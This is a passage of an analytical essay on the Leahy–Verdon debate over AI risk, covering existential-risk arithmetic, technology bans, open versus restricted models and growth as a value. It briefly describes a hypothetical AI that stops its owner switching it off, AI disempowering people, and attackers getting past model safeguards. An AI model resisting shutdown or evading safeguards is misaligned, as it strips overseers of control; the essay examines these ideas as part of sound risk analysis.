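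Bostrom thinks general protection against inventions that let individuals kill millions would require constant worldwide surveillance, perhaps before anyone makes such an invention. Verdon could use the dice argument against this. He regards concentrated power as an existential risk in its own right, and if a surveillance state had some chance each decade of becoming a permanent tyranny, that risk would also accumulate. Leahy's arithmetic therefore supports reducing every irreversible risk, including those created by the protective measures.

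### The good record so far

The obvious objection is that nobody has drawn a black ball yet. One commentator on the debate thought this was the good argument in Verdon's thermodynamics: technology has done more good than harm since the industrial revolution, so people should carry on. Bostrom grants most of the premise, calling the effect of past inventions overwhelmingly positive and noting that the world's population has grown about a thousandfold in ten thousand years. But he attributes the absence of a black ball to luck, because he doesn't think people have been particularly careful.

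The usual reply is that survivors would see a clean record however dangerous the urn was, because nobody would be left to examine the record after a fatal draw. This weakens the objection, but how much is disputable. Suppose two urns are equally likely at the start, one with no black balls and one in which a tenth of the balls are black. The chance of twenty harmless draws from the dangerous urn is 12%, so by ordinary reasoning, someone who has seen twenty harmless draws should lower the probability of that urn from 50% to 11%.

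The good record seems to deserve some weight. Defenders of the reply object that nobody could have observed the alternative. But the philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who is still alive after an entire firing squad has shot at him. The prisoner couldn't have observed his own death either, yet he has good reason to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss.

The record can't support a strong conclusion, because the relevant part of it is short. Nuclear weapons have existed for about eighty years. Even if they had carried a 1% risk of ending civilization every year, the chance of surviving those eighty years would have been 45%. The record for natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes is far longer, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate, based partly on how long other mammals have lasted, that these threaten humanity with extinction less than once in 870,000 years.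 Nobody can make a similar estimate for inventions that don't exist yet. Surviving weaker technologies may also be poor evidence that stronger ones are safe.

Near misses are more useful as evidence, because people survive to describe them. Leahy told Verdon that civilization had almost destroyed itself twice during the Cold War, and that each time a single person prevented the use of a nuclear weapon. He presumably meant Vasily Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer who reportedly opposed firing a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and Stanislav Petrov, who in 1983 judged a Soviet warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. The yearly risk can't be calculated from these cases. Petrov's superiors might also have doubted the warning, and a nuclear war might not have ended civilization for good. But the cases make it hard to explain the peaceful outcome by good institutions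 alone.

### Whether slowing down helps

If every major invention carries a 1% risk of ruin, a civilization has a 37% chance of surviving a hundred of them, whether it makes them in ten years or in a thousand. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this kind of model "Russian roulette", after earlier work by the economist Chad Jones. In such a model, stopping reduces the total risk, but making the same inventions more slowly does not.

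Other risks build up with time. A large nuclear arsenal, for example, is dangerous every year. If a civilization spends fifty years at a stage with a yearly risk of 1%, its chance of ruin is 39%, but if it passes through in twenty-five years, the chance is 22%. Acceleration helps if later stages are safer. Staying forever at a risky stage is fatal because the yearly risk never goes away. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that richer societies are willing to sacrifice more for safety, so risk may first rise and then fall as technology advances. In a revised version (2025), they concluded that the rate of technological growth that minimises total risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

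This is a much better argument for growth than anything that follows from the Crooks fluctuation theorem, but it depends on conditions that Leahy would contest. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that everything relevant to risk speeds up together, or that a planner sets sensible safety policy in response. They acknowledge that acceleration can raise risk when policy fails badly enough, and Leahy thinks today's institutions are failing.

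One of their examples illustrates his worry. Technology makes the world more dangerous over time, while safety measures improve on a separate timetable and divide the danger by roughly the square of the time elapsed. If the danger from technology grows like the square root of time, total future risk is finite. If acceleration makes it grow like time to the power of 1.5, the yearly risk still falls, but so slowly that total risk is infinite and the chance of long-run survival is zero. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly finds that if advanced AI does nothing to reduce existential risk, faster growth raises the yearly chance of extinction. Much therefore depends on whether acceleration also speeds up safety research and improvements in institutions.

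Thorstad (2022) argued in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that high estimates of risk tend to weaken the case for reducing it. If the risk is 20% every century and people can never lower it for long, humanity can expect to survive about four more centuries. Removing all of this century's risk would raise that to five. At a constant risk of 1%, the same effort would also gain only one century. Preventing one danger therefore achieves fairly little if the dangers never end, so Leahy's case is strongest if the risk is high now but people can lower it permanently.

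### Why Leahy counts AI as such a risk

Leahy said little in the debate about why AI in particular would be fatal, though he compared building it to genetically engineering "super tigers", which people would at least want to discuss first. He had given his reasons in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023). He argued that humans, not chimpanzees, control the planet because intelligence lets humans reshape their surroundings to suit their goals, and that companies are building machines that may become much more intelligent than people. More energy, knowledge and resources would help such a machine pursue any goal, so by default it would disempower anyone in its way, even if it didn't hate people.

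The interviewer, Spencer Greenberg, asked why nobody would just turn the AI off. Leahy described a robot whose only aim is to fetch coffee as fast as possible. It will stop its owner from switching it off, because then it couldn't fetch coffee. This argument applies most clearly to a machine with a single fixed aim, and Leahy said his better answer now was that people wouldn't want to turn AI off. Companies' share prices depended on deploying these systems widely, and hobbyists were running freely available models on their own computers, which Leahy had helped make possible at EleutherAI. His example of the danger was AutoGPT, an early program that ran GPT-4 in a loop to make plans, search the web and act on the results. He didn't think AutoGPT itself was dangerous, but he expected the world to end through systems of that type.

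Greenberg also suggested that an intelligent machine would know what its owner meant. Leahy replied that a system can understand what people want without caring about it. He pointed out that users had broken ChatGPT's safeguards within hours of its release, although capable engineers had tried hard to prevent this. Leahy describes modern AI as grown rather than written, because a neural network consists of billions of numbers that a training process adjusts, and its makers can't determine its aims by reading those numbers.

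By 2025 Leahy was putting more emphasis on speed. In an interview with The Great Simplification, he defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can do anything a person can do on a computer, and superintelligence as one more capable than all of humanity together. He expected superintelligence to follow AGI very quickly, because thousands of copies of an AGI could work on AI research day and night and share whatever any one of them learned. The host, Nate Hagens, objected that science also requires measurements in the physical world. Leahy agreed, but said AI research is an exception because it mostly concerns software. If he is right, AI systems may go from being correctable to being beyond correction in very little time.

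Unlike Bostrom's easy bomb, which needs somebody who wants to use it, an AI system could, in Leahy's view, cause a catastrophe that none of its makers or users intended. He worries even about the case he considers optimistic, in which a superintelligence obeys its owner, because he knows of no person or group he would trust with that much power.

### What Leahy proposes

In 2024 Leahy published *The Compendium*, an introduction to AI risk for non-technical readers, with Gabriel Alfour, Chris Scammell, Andrea Miotti and Adam Shimi. Leahy discussed it in the Future of Life Institute's *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI*. *The Compendium* divides those racing to build AGI into five overlapping groups: utopians who think they must build it first to bring about a good future, large technology companies that want power, accelerationists who think technology is good in itself,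 zealots who want AI to replace humanity, and opportunists.

Leahy blames the race on incentives more than on bad people. Each developer can say that somebody less careful will build AGI if it stops, and researchers who refuse to take part leave the work to those who are willing. He therefore puts little faith in voluntary promises. He said that a developer who truly felt trapped in a race would ask governments, newspapers and unions for help stopping everyone at once. He thinks no private company should build AGI in the foreseeable future, and that humanity should decide democratically whether to ever build it. In his view, neither he nor any company has the right to make that decision for everyone else.

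Leahy's proposals had become more specific by mid-2026. In Modern CTO's *Confronting Plummeting Birth Rates & Banning Superintelligence with Connor Leahy*, he compared AI development to driving in thick fog with a cliff somewhere ahead. A sensible driver would either crawl or pull over, and he wants to pull over. He proposes making it a crime to try to build superintelligence, even if the attempt fails, as it is with a nuclear bomb. Governments would also regulate the steps that lead there, above all the use of AI to build better AI without human involvement. America and China would each check that the other was complying. The ban would not cover tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and Leahy would loosen the rules as scientists came to understand more.

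It is hard to say exactly what such a law would forbid. ControlAI borrowed its definition from a bill by the American senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which Leahy summarised as covering autonomous software that could threaten the existence of the United States government. He admits that this is broad, but says it has to be because nobody knows where the danger begins. A regulator can't test whether a system meets that definition until somebody has built it, so in practice regulators would probably have to rely mostly on the rules for earlier steps.

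Others would prefer to develop AI very slowly. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a ceiling on the existential risk that each leading company may create, for example 1% a month, which adds up to about 11% over a year. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models such a ceiling using the group's estimates, in which full-speed development carries a 75% risk of catastrophe over eighteen months. To stay under a similar ceiling, a company would have to make its final model about 57 times safer. That means halving the danger almost six times, and each halving would take 2.9 months even if the company devoted all its computing power to safety research. In one version of Gan's model, a company that puts safety research first and then resumes development reduces the risk to 8%, and its customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

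These figures depend on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Leahy is pessimistic. In 2023 he guessed that the world's best physicists could work out how neural networks function in about ten years if they all switched to the problem. In 2026 he spoke of three generations of scientists, mathematicians and philosophers for the harder task of controlling superintelligence. If removing the bad faces takes that long, a delay of a year or two won't be enough, and stopping is the only safe choice.

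Verdon told Leahy in the debate that it was too early for such measures. Leahy has since rejected the idea of waiting for a disaster to persuade governments. He said in 2026 that there had already been many warning shots, with little result. He compared the task to the American civil rights movement, whose famous moments came after decades of organising, and argued that campaigners must have their bills and public support ready before a crisis. He thinks a large enough disaster might convince everybody, but by then it could be too late to act.

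## Whether any technology should be banned or kept secret

Leahy wants a law against building superintelligence, but he first asked Verdon a much milder question, whether society should ever ban a technology. A flat no would have made further discussion of AI pointless, because someone who would ban nothing won't ban superintelligence, however dangerous it turns out to be. Verdon would commit himself to very little by saying yes, since he could still deny that AI should be banned.

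Verdon eventually agreed that some technologies should be banned or kept secret. The chapter on the question lasts nearly sixteen minutes, and one listener who took notes thought about ten had passed before Verdon responded to it. The listener, whose own views were somewhat closer to e/acc, wrote an hour into the debate that this answer was the only concrete thing anyone had said so far. It was still a real concession, because it rules out the purest version of e/acc, in which markets alone sort good inventions from bad ones. That leaves the two men to argue about which technologies to ban and who should decide.

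### Leaded gasoline and the false vacuum

Verdon and Leahy next discussed leaded gasoline for about eight minutes. From the 1920s, oil companies added a lead compound to gasoline because it was a cheap way to stop engines from knocking. Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous, and the exhaust harmed children's brains. Drivers got a smoother engine while everyone who lived near a road breathed the lead, so drivers had little reason to pay more for a cleaner fuel. Governments ended the practice, and Algeria, the last country to sell leaded gasoline for cars, stopped in 2021.

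Leaded gasoline is an awkward example for Verdon, who expects buyers to refuse harmful products. The liability he favours might have helped, but a court would have had to trace one child's lower test scores to one company's lead. The example is less of a problem for his belief in trial and error. Leaded gasoline did great harm for decades, but people survived to measure it and change the law, so a believer in experiment can accept a ban of this kind. Leahy needed an example in which no one survives the first mistake, and he used the false vacuum.

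Physicists think of empty space as the state in which every field has settled at its lowest energy. But the fields may have settled in a dip that isn't the lowest one, like a ball resting in a hollow partway down a hillside. Space would then be a false vacuum. If a small region of it reached the lower state, it would form a bubble with energy

E(r) = 4πr²σ − (4/3)πr³ε

Here r is the bubble's radius, σ is the energy needed per unit area of its wall, and ε is the energy released per unit volume that changes state. A small bubble needs more energy to grow than its growth releases, so it shrinks away. Once the radius exceeds 2σ/ε, growth releases more energy than it needs, and the bubble expands at close to the speed of light, destroying every atom inside it. Measurements of two particles, the Higgs boson and the top quark, suggest that our vacuum may be a false one, though it should last far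 longer than the universe's current age. Nobody knows how to make it collapse, and cosmic rays have collided at higher energies than any accelerator can reach without triggering a collapse.

Leahy asked Verdon to suppose that somebody had found a way to build a vacuum device. According to the listener's notes, the discussion focused on whether such a discovery would doom humanity and whether its discoverer should hide it. The example is far-fetched, but it exposes a weakness in Verdon's case for spreading power widely. His analogy with fault-tolerant quantum computers works only when the whole survives the failure of a part. A single failure with a vacuum device destroys everything, and because owning one gives no protection against another, each extra holder adds to the danger. If each holder has a 1 in 1,000 chance of using it in a given year, a thousand holders create a yearly risk of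 63%.

### Dangerous aliens

Verdon countered with the example of hostile aliens, who might kill a civilization that had invented too little, whereas a vacuum device would kill one that had invented too much. He was right that prohibition also carries risks, and the conversation moved on to how much risk each man would tolerate.

Verdon's example of aliens doesn't answer Leahy's example of a method for destroying the universe. That method would be useless against aliens, except perhaps as a threat, and a civilization could keep it secret while building every other weapon. The aliens are an argument against halting technology in general, not against keeping one method secret.

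Hostile aliens are also a weak reason to hurry. If they are no likelier to arrive than the natural disasters that threaten extinction less than once in 870,000 years, a ten-year delay adds a risk of about 1 in 87,000 at most. The delay is worth it if it reduces the risk from a dangerous invention by more than that. Verdon's point is much stronger if the aliens stand for human rivals, who certainly exist. The debate turned to war and global competition about half an hour later.

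### Plans for a fighter aircraft

Leahy asked whether the blueprints for the F-16, an American fighter aircraft, should be open-source. According to the listener's notes, he repeatedly demanded an answer, then explained that he was only probing Verdon's intuition. He immediately went on to ask whether an AI able to design an F-16 should be open-source. The implied argument is that anyone who would keep the blueprints secret has the same reason to keep secret an AI that would produce them on request.

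The F-16 was a poor example, as even one of Leahy's defenders admitted. Someone with the blueprints would still need factories, special alloys, a jet engine and a trained pilot, and an air force could shoot down the finished aircraft. Secrecy about the design is therefore only a small part of what keeps F-16s out of the wrong hands.

A month later, Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, similarly asked Marc Andreessen whether he would open-source the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. Fortune (2024) reported the exchange, which also touched on whether governments should take charge of the most advanced AI research. Khosla was worried about China and thought America was in a "tech economic war" with it. His example involves higher stakes than Leahy's but has the same gap, since a bomb's design is of little use without plutonium or enriched uranium.

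The gap is much smaller for AI itself. Anyone may download the parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers adjusted during training. They then have the finished system and can copy it for almost nothing. Running it takes computing power, but far less than training it did. Publishing a model is therefore more like giving away aircraft than blueprints. A user would still need a factory to build an aircraft that an AI designed, but not to do damage with an AI that breaks into computers. Leahy's second question was much better than his first, but the F-16 example made it look weaker than it was.

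### Conditional questions

Leahy later explained that he was using these examples to ask conditional questions, which have the form "if X were true, would you accept Y?" and come before any argument about X. His own example was whether someone who believed AGI was dangerous would agree that nobody should open-source it. If the answer is no, he reasoned, arguing about the danger is pointless, because winning that argument wouldn't change the other person's mind about open-sourcing it. If the answer is yes, the danger is a crux, meaning that someone who changed their mind about it would also change their mind about the main question, and the debaters can spend their time on it.

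He said that people often hear such a question as a claim that X is true, and reply that it isn't. He also said that more than one person he had debated would publish AGI even if it were dangerous, so the question does distinguish between views people actually hold. He acknowledged that the method works poorly when an opponent uses up the time by taking twenty minutes to answer yes or no.

The listener with the notes objected that Leahy's hypotheticals assumed AI was a machine that would kill everyone, without arguing for it. Nobody wants to build such a machine, so in the listener's view the only dispute was whether AI is one. The listener wanted Leahy to state his claim about AI directly, hear Verdon's reasons for thinking the risk low, and reply to them.

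As a point of logic the objection fails. Someone who says that a match will be off if it rains hasn't predicted rain. But it is a fair complaint about how Leahy used the method. By his own account, he should have turned to the danger of AI once Verdon accepted the conditional. Verdon had agreed that some technologies deserve a ban within the first half hour, yet the short chapter on AI starts 57 minutes after the ban question. The listener heard nothing resembling a direct argument for the danger until about two hours and forty minutes in. (One of Leahy's supporters replied that he had been making the argument all along, because AI was only one example of his general worry about irreversible technologies. That is true, but it doesn't explain why AI is one of them.)

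Verdon also had some reason to be slow to answer. Leahy told him the F-16 question was only a probe and then used it to ask about AI, so Verdon could reasonably suspect that each small concession would lead to a larger one he couldn't yet see. Leahy might have got quicker answers by announcing both steps at the start.

Asking what follows if AGI is "dangerous" is also a problem because danger comes in degrees. Suppose Verdon thinks that keeping advanced AI in a few hands carries a 5% risk of permanent tyranny, and considers such tyranny about as bad as extinction. He should then oppose publication only if it would add more than 5 percentage points to the risk of extinction. To be consistent, he should favor publishing if "dangerous" means an added risk of 1%, and withholding if it means 50%. It would have been better to ask how much danger it would take to change his mind. The debaters came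 close to this when they discussed risk tolerances, but that chapter lasts two and a half minutes.

### Attackers and defenders

The argument about secrecy depends on whether openness helps defenders more than attackers, and whether that varies by technology. Verdon's general view is that widely available AI lets people protect themselves against whoever would otherwise monopolise it. Leahy had met this argument in an earlier debate with the programmer George Hotz. According to ML Street Talk's summary, Hotz expected AI to seek power but thought that distributing it widely would stop any single system from dominating. Leahy replied that general AI could ignore or harm people unless someone first worked out how to give it human values. If he is right, wide distribution would produce many uncontrolled systems, which might check one another without protecting people.

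One commenter on the debate compared machine guns with engineered viruses. Machine guns don't threaten civilization, because a government can have a hundred for every one that a private person buys or builds. An engineered virus that spread silently and killed late might, because genetic material is cheap to make, while treating each patient takes a great deal of labour and equipment. Openness could therefore be harmless for one technology and disastrous for another.

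| What somebody publishes | What an attacker still needs | What defenders can do |
|---|---|---|
| F-16 blueprints | Factories, materials, pilots | Shoot the aircraft down |
| A tool that finds software flaws | A computer and a target with an unfixed flaw | Write one fix and copy it to every machine |
| A recipe for a dangerous virus | A laboratory and some skill | Develop vaccines and treat people one at a time |
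| A method for collapsing the false vacuum | The device | Nothing |

Verdon's optimism fits the second row best, at least once defenders have had time to act. Leahy's view fits the last two rows, and he would put superintelligence near the bottom. Both men could be right about openness in different cases, so they made no progress by arguing about it in general.

### Evidence from open and restricted models

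Both kinds of release have become far more consequential since the debate. In November 2025, the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by Yoshua Bengio, said that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. The safeguards on closed models are also unreliable. The report found that models were getting better at resisting malicious instructions, but that sophisticated attackers given ten attempts still got past the safeguards about half the time. If the attempts are independent, each has about a 7% chance of success, and at least one of fifty attempts would succeed about 97% of the time.

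A company that runs a closed model can at least notice the fifty attempts and block the account, but nobody can do that when the model runs on an attacker's own machine. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* says open-weight models widen access and allow research that would not otherwise happen, but warns that users can retrain them to bypass their safeguards and that nobody can contain them after release. It rejects a simple choice between open and closed models. IISD, a sustainable development institute, similarly reports that the 2026 edition of Bengio's review found misuse of open-weight models especially hard to prevent and trace.

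For software, the best evidence comes from Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to withhold a model called Claude Mythos Preview from general release. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the company called the model "strikingly capable" at finding and exploiting flaws in existing code. It published a 244-page description of the model, its first for a model it had not made commercially available. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to a group of defenders, including Amazon's cloud business. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, and reported that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

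Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that happens to be very good at finding software flaws. It resembles Leahy's AI that can design an F-16, because a company can't easily publish the useful abilities without the dangerous one. Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start, rather than publish the model or keep it secret. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Begins Project Glasswing to Hunt Software Flaws With AI*, the company thought that the same abilities could help defenders, or make attacks more frequent and destructive if they spread too quickly.

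The value of a head start depends on how quickly defenders use it. If they fix a fifth of the remaining flaws each month, 51% are left after three months and 7% after a year. An open model of equal ability would thus do much less harm if it arrived after a year than after three months. Real repairs are less even, since browsers often update themselves within days but old equipment in hospitals and factories may never get a fix. Each published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was.

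Verdon could fairly object that a private company chose who would be protected first. Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups, whose software nearly everyone uses. A developer outside the consortium had to wait for others to find the flaws. Still, the case counts equally against releasing every model as soon as it exists, because defenders gain most from a tool like this before attackers have it, and against permanent secrecy, because smaller organisations also have flaws to find.

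Attackers were meanwhile getting help from weaker systems. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* describes underground markets that sell ready-made AI tools to people with little skill. It also describes an AI agent that placed in the top 5% of teams in a major cybersecurity competition in 2025.

The figures for biology are more worrying, because a fix for the human body can't simply be copied from person to person. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an analysis of the same review, says that 23% of the highest-performing biological AI tools have high potential for misuse and that 61.5% of those are fully open-source. About one in seven of the best tools is therefore both risky and freely available. Of 375 tools surveyed, only 3%, or about eleven, had any safeguards. The misuse ratings describe what somebody could do with the tools,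 not actual attacks. But the figures suggest that researchers publish biological tools by habit, without first asking whether openness favours the defender.

Leahy doubts that restricting the large companies' models would be enough. In a November 2024 interview, he said he wouldn't be surprised if open-source developers built the first AGI, though he thought a big company was more likely to. He argued that companies take fewer wild risks as they grow, while thousands of independent programmers will try almost anything. This is Verdon's argument for variance, but Leahy draws the opposite conclusion from it. Leahy also said that some open-source work had surprised him, but he wouldn't say which when the interviewer asked.

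Verdon has since debated Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, whose position starts from this distinction between technologies. Buterin calls his view d/acc, where the "d" stands for defence, among other things. He wants to speed up technologies that protect people while avoiding both concentrated power and loss of control. In a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, the two spent about eighteen minutes on open source, open hardware and AI that runs on people's own devices. D/acc turns the disagreement into a practical question of which technologies to speed up, but a general-purpose model is hard to classify because the same system can serve attack and defence.

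### What would settle it

The test is already under way for software. Open models tend to catch up with closed ones, so researchers can record how many of the flaws that Mythos Preview found remain unfixed when an open model can find them too, and whether losses from attacks then rise. If losses stay flat, Verdon will have good evidence that defenders can cope with openness after a short delay, whereas a jump would mean that the delay was too short or that publishing the open model was a mistake. Anthropic said it would report within 90 days on what it had learned from Project Glasswing. That would help, but the company has an interest in showing that its restriction worked, so independent counts from insurers and public agencies would be more convincing.

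The harms of restriction also need to be measured. Because Verdon fears that closed AI will concentrate power, a fair comparison would track how many organisations can use the best models, how long others wait for them, and whether those with early access use it to shut out competitors.

To test whether an AI tool would make biological attacks easier, researchers can give two groups of novices the same harmless laboratory tasks, let only one group use the AI, and compare how far they get. Publishing a dangerous tool to see whether epidemics follow would be unacceptable. If the groups do equally well, the tool adds little to what an attacker could already do. If the AI group does much better, the tool's makers should withhold it until vaccines and detection can keep pace. Leahy's worry about a superintelligence that acts on its own is harder to test, because results from weaker systems may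 not apply to one that can resist correction.

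## Whether growth can be the measure of what is good

Verdon and Leahy argued about whether a civilization that uses more energy is better than one that uses less. Experiments can't settle that question, though they can show how much an AI tool helps an attacker. The argument is in the chapters on growth and value (from 44:35), is and ought (57:47) and morality (1:33:58), which together last 38 minutes.

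The dispute depends on the difference between final and instrumental goals. People want a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it leads to something else. Most people want money instrumentally, and would stop wanting it if it couldn't buy anything. Leahy seems to accept growth as an instrumental goal, but he understood Verdon to be offering it as the final one, the standard for judging everything else. One of Leahy's supporters said that Verdon defined the good as faster growth, and Leahy wanted to add an exception for growth that kills you.

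### Friendship and Hume's point

According to the listener who took notes, and who warned that the conversation was chaotic, Verdon asked how Leahy's values could be anything other than growth. Leahy said he liked puppies, happiness and friendship. Verdon asked why Leahy liked friendship, then answered his own question by saying that evolution had hard-coded it in humans. Leahy replied, as he did many times, that Verdon was confusing what is with what ought to be.

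The charge goes back to the Scottish philosopher David Hume, who complained in 1740 that writers on morals went from describing how things are to saying how they ought to be without explaining the step. Facts alone can't establish what anyone should do without a further premise about what is worth wanting. For example, the fact that smoking causes cancer implies that people should avoid smoking only if we add that they should avoid cancer, a premise that may be obvious but doesn't come from research on tobacco.

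The listener thought Leahy's charge was false and that he was using a fancy phrase to discredit Verdon. One reader of the notes thought the charge was true, and another said Leahy should have explained the mistake on the spot so that the audience could see it. Whether the charge is true depends largely on what Verdon meant. If he was only explaining where Leahy's fondness for friendship came from, he made no mistake. People who cooperated probably did leave more descendants, and that is a purely factual claim about the past. But the explanation would have been irrelevant, because Leahy could accept all of it and still value friendship.

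Verdon had begun by asking how Leahy's values could be anything other than growth, so he more likely meant that anyone who values friendship really values growth, because friendship evolved to serve it. But people don't necessarily value the thing a desire evolved to serve. Evolution gave people a desire for sex because sex produced children, yet a couple who use contraception can want sex without wanting children. The mistake is about psychology, and Hume's objection applies only if Verdon also concluded that Leahy ought to value growth because his other values came from it. Leahy was right that the argument fails, but he didn't point out the psychological mistake, which is the simpler reason.

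Leahy doesn't reject Verdon's physical picture outright. In an interview recorded on the day of the debate, he described life as a process that "rides entropy", according to ML Street Talk, and divided morality into epistemological, decision-theoretic and aesthetic aspects. He presumably meant what is true, how to act on one's aims, and which aims appeal to a person. Physics can inform people's beliefs and actions, but Verdon also needs it to determine what they should want.

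### Pain as a signal

Verdon has since turned the argument about friendship into a general theory. On Manifold in 2026, he described pleasure and pain as noisy signals of how likely someone is to persist, either in person or through their genes and ideas. In his account, pain is a sign of possible death, and a break-up hurts because it lowers the chance of having children. He proposes maximising persistence itself instead of pursuing these signals, and he thinks physics can measure it objectively through the capture of free energy. He offers this as an alternative to hedonic utilitarianism, the view that the best action produces the most pleasure and the least suffering. He said that pursuing pleasure directly leads to slot machines, drugs and people lost in virtual reality.

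Drilling a tooth without an anaesthetic hurts a great deal but makes the patient no less likely to survive. In Verdon's theory the pain is a false alarm, so a patient who knows this has no reason to object to it. Patients still pay for the anaesthetic because they care about the pain itself, whatever it evolved to signal. When critics asked Verdon why he wanted to maximise suffering, he answered that suffering isn't an objective quantity in physics. He may be right, but goodness isn't an objective quantity in physics either. Energy use is easy to measure, but that doesn't make it a measure of what is good, since mass is also easy to measure and nobody thinks a heavier civilization is better.

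Hume's point allows Verdon to offer "accelerate or die" only as advice to people who want to be part of the future. Almost everybody wants to survive, and that wish supplies the premise that physics can't. But growth is then a means to survival, and it stops being good when it threatens survival, which is the exception Leahy asked for.

Verdon also told Hsu that nobody has the power to stop progress. If he is right, there is no need to recommend it. Inevitability is also no reason to approve of something or to feel a duty to help it happen, as we can see from the fact that the sun will one day make the Earth uninhabitable.

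### The free-energy exchange

Around the start of the chapter on morality, by the listener's account, Leahy pointed out to the audience that e/acc wasn't about maximising entropy after all. Verdon agreed and said it was about maximising free energy. Leahy asked whether e/acc should then want to collapse the false vacuum, the catastrophe he had used earlier as an example of dangerous knowledge. The listener called this bad faith, since Verdon obviously didn't want to destroy the universe, and thought Leahy's whole strategy was to make his opponent state a goal and then take the wording to its extreme.

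Another commentator agreed that Leahy had debated very poorly but defended his question about collapsing the vacuum. When people say they value something, others assume they would make reasonable exceptions. But Verdon says his ideas come from physics, and the exponent in the Crooks fluctuation theorem contains the entropy produced, with no correction terms for such exceptions. Collapsing the vacuum looks like a way to dissipate a huge amount of free energy, so the commentator thought it fair to ask whether Verdon's theory recommends it. A supporter of Leahy thought he also just wanted to know the answer. Leahy expects an uncontrolled superintelligence to be about as final as a vacuum collapse, and some people do accept the end of humanity to keep their philosophy consistent.

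Verdon's wording made his position harder to defend. For a system at constant temperature, free energy is

F = E − TS

where E is energy, T is temperature and S is entropy. Such a system, left alone, tends to lose free energy, so maximising it runs against the tendency on which Verdon bases his case. The commentator who defended Leahy's question suggested that Verdon should have spoken of maximising the rate at which free energy dissipates. That would match the 2022 notes, but it would also make the question harder to escape.

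One reader doubted that vacuum decay counts at all, because free energy is energy available for work and it is hard to see how anyone could harness the energy that the collapse releases. In a simpler case, one mole of gas at room temperature loses about 1,700 joules of free energy when it doubles its volume. If the gas pushes a piston as it expands, it can lift a 10-kilogram weight by up to 17 metres. It loses the same amount of free energy when it expands into an empty chamber, but does no work.

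A vacuum collapse resembles the gas rushing into the empty chamber. The bubble's wall would destroy any machine built to capture the released energy. In the simplest calculations, that energy goes into speeding up the wall, so it isn't clear how much would become heat. Whether Verdon should want the collapse therefore depends on which quantity he wants to maximise.

| Quantity to maximise | Would a collapse increase it? | What else the goal implies |
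|---|---|---|
| Free energy left unspent | No | A civilization should burn as little as possible |
| Rate at which free energy dissipates | Yes, if the released energy becomes heat | Waste is as good as use |
| Free energy that a civilization captures to maintain itself and grow | No, because the civilization is gone | Somebody must decide what counts as a civilization |

Verdon described his measure to Hsu in roughly the terms of the last row. This is a good answer to Leahy, but it doesn't follow from the theorem. If anything, the exponent would favour letting the gas escape over using it to push the piston, because the escape produces more entropy. Verdon has to add the preference for civilization himself, so he can avoid recommending the end of the universe only by giving up the claim that physics alone determines what is good.

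### Goodhart's law

Leahy had made a similar argument about fifty minutes into the video. As the listener understood him, he said that someone who cares about growth can't care about anything else. One of his supporters identified this with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure used as a stand-in for a goal stops tracking that goal once someone pursues the measure hard enough. The British economist Charles Goodhart noticed the problem in the 1970s in monetary policy, where statistical patterns broke down when officials tried to use them for control.

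Suppose a country's well-being is 10g − g², where g is its yearly growth in per cent. Raising growth from 1% to 4% lifts well-being from 9 to 24, so over that range growth looks like an excellent measure of it. Well-being peaks at 25 when growth is 5%, then falls to zero at 10% and −24 at 12%. Somebody whose goal is growth rather than well-being will keep raising growth past 5% and count each increase as an improvement, even though well-being is falling.

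Leahy objects to growth as the measure of what is good for the same reason that Verdon objects to pleasure. Verdon thinks pleasure is a stand-in for persistence, and that people who pursue it too hard end up with something worthless.

The listener objected that such reasoning could discredit any goal. By that logic, someone who loves puppies and friendship would let everyone starve, because people would be too busy cuddling puppies to grow food. Someone who wants to stop AI would welcome human extinction, because that would stop AI. The supporter replied that stopping AI is only a means to an end, which Leahy presumably hopes to drop some day, and that he has no reason to pursue it if doing so would sacrifice the lives he wants to save. In the supporter's view, Verdon judges what is good by growth, so he has no other standard to appeal to when growth turns harmful.

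This reply answers the AI example but not the puppy example, since Leahy seems to value friendship for its own sake. Having several final goals helps somewhat. Suppose value is growth multiplied by friendship, and a society has ten units of effort to divide between them. It does best by giving five to each, for a score of 25, and scores nothing if it puts everything into one. But it still spends no effort on puppies, because they aren't in the formula. Anyone who pursues a fixed list of goals without limit will sacrifice whatever the list leaves out, and people are bad at writing complete lists.

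Leahy's objection therefore applies to any stated goal, including his own, if someone treats the statement as complete and has the power to pursue it to the end. He can accept that, because he isn't asking anyone to maximise friendship. His supporter pointed out that Leahy expects a superintelligence with the wrong goals to do the same, pursuing them to the limit at the expense of everything people value.

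The objection defeats Verdon only if growth is his single final goal, and the evidence on that is mixed. Hsu suggested to him in 2026 that e/acc judges a civilization as a visiting alien might, by how much energy it captures. The aliens would be impressed by one that used half its sun's output, which for humanity would mean about ten trillion times as much power as it uses now. Hsu called this quite a different goal from human happiness, and Verdon said this was a fair description of e/acc's goal.

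Mowshowitz noted that Verdon briefly but clearly granted, at least once in the debate, that free energy and growth aren't his only final values. Mowshowitz also thought Verdon was unclear about whether he valued civilization in its own right and kept switching his answer.

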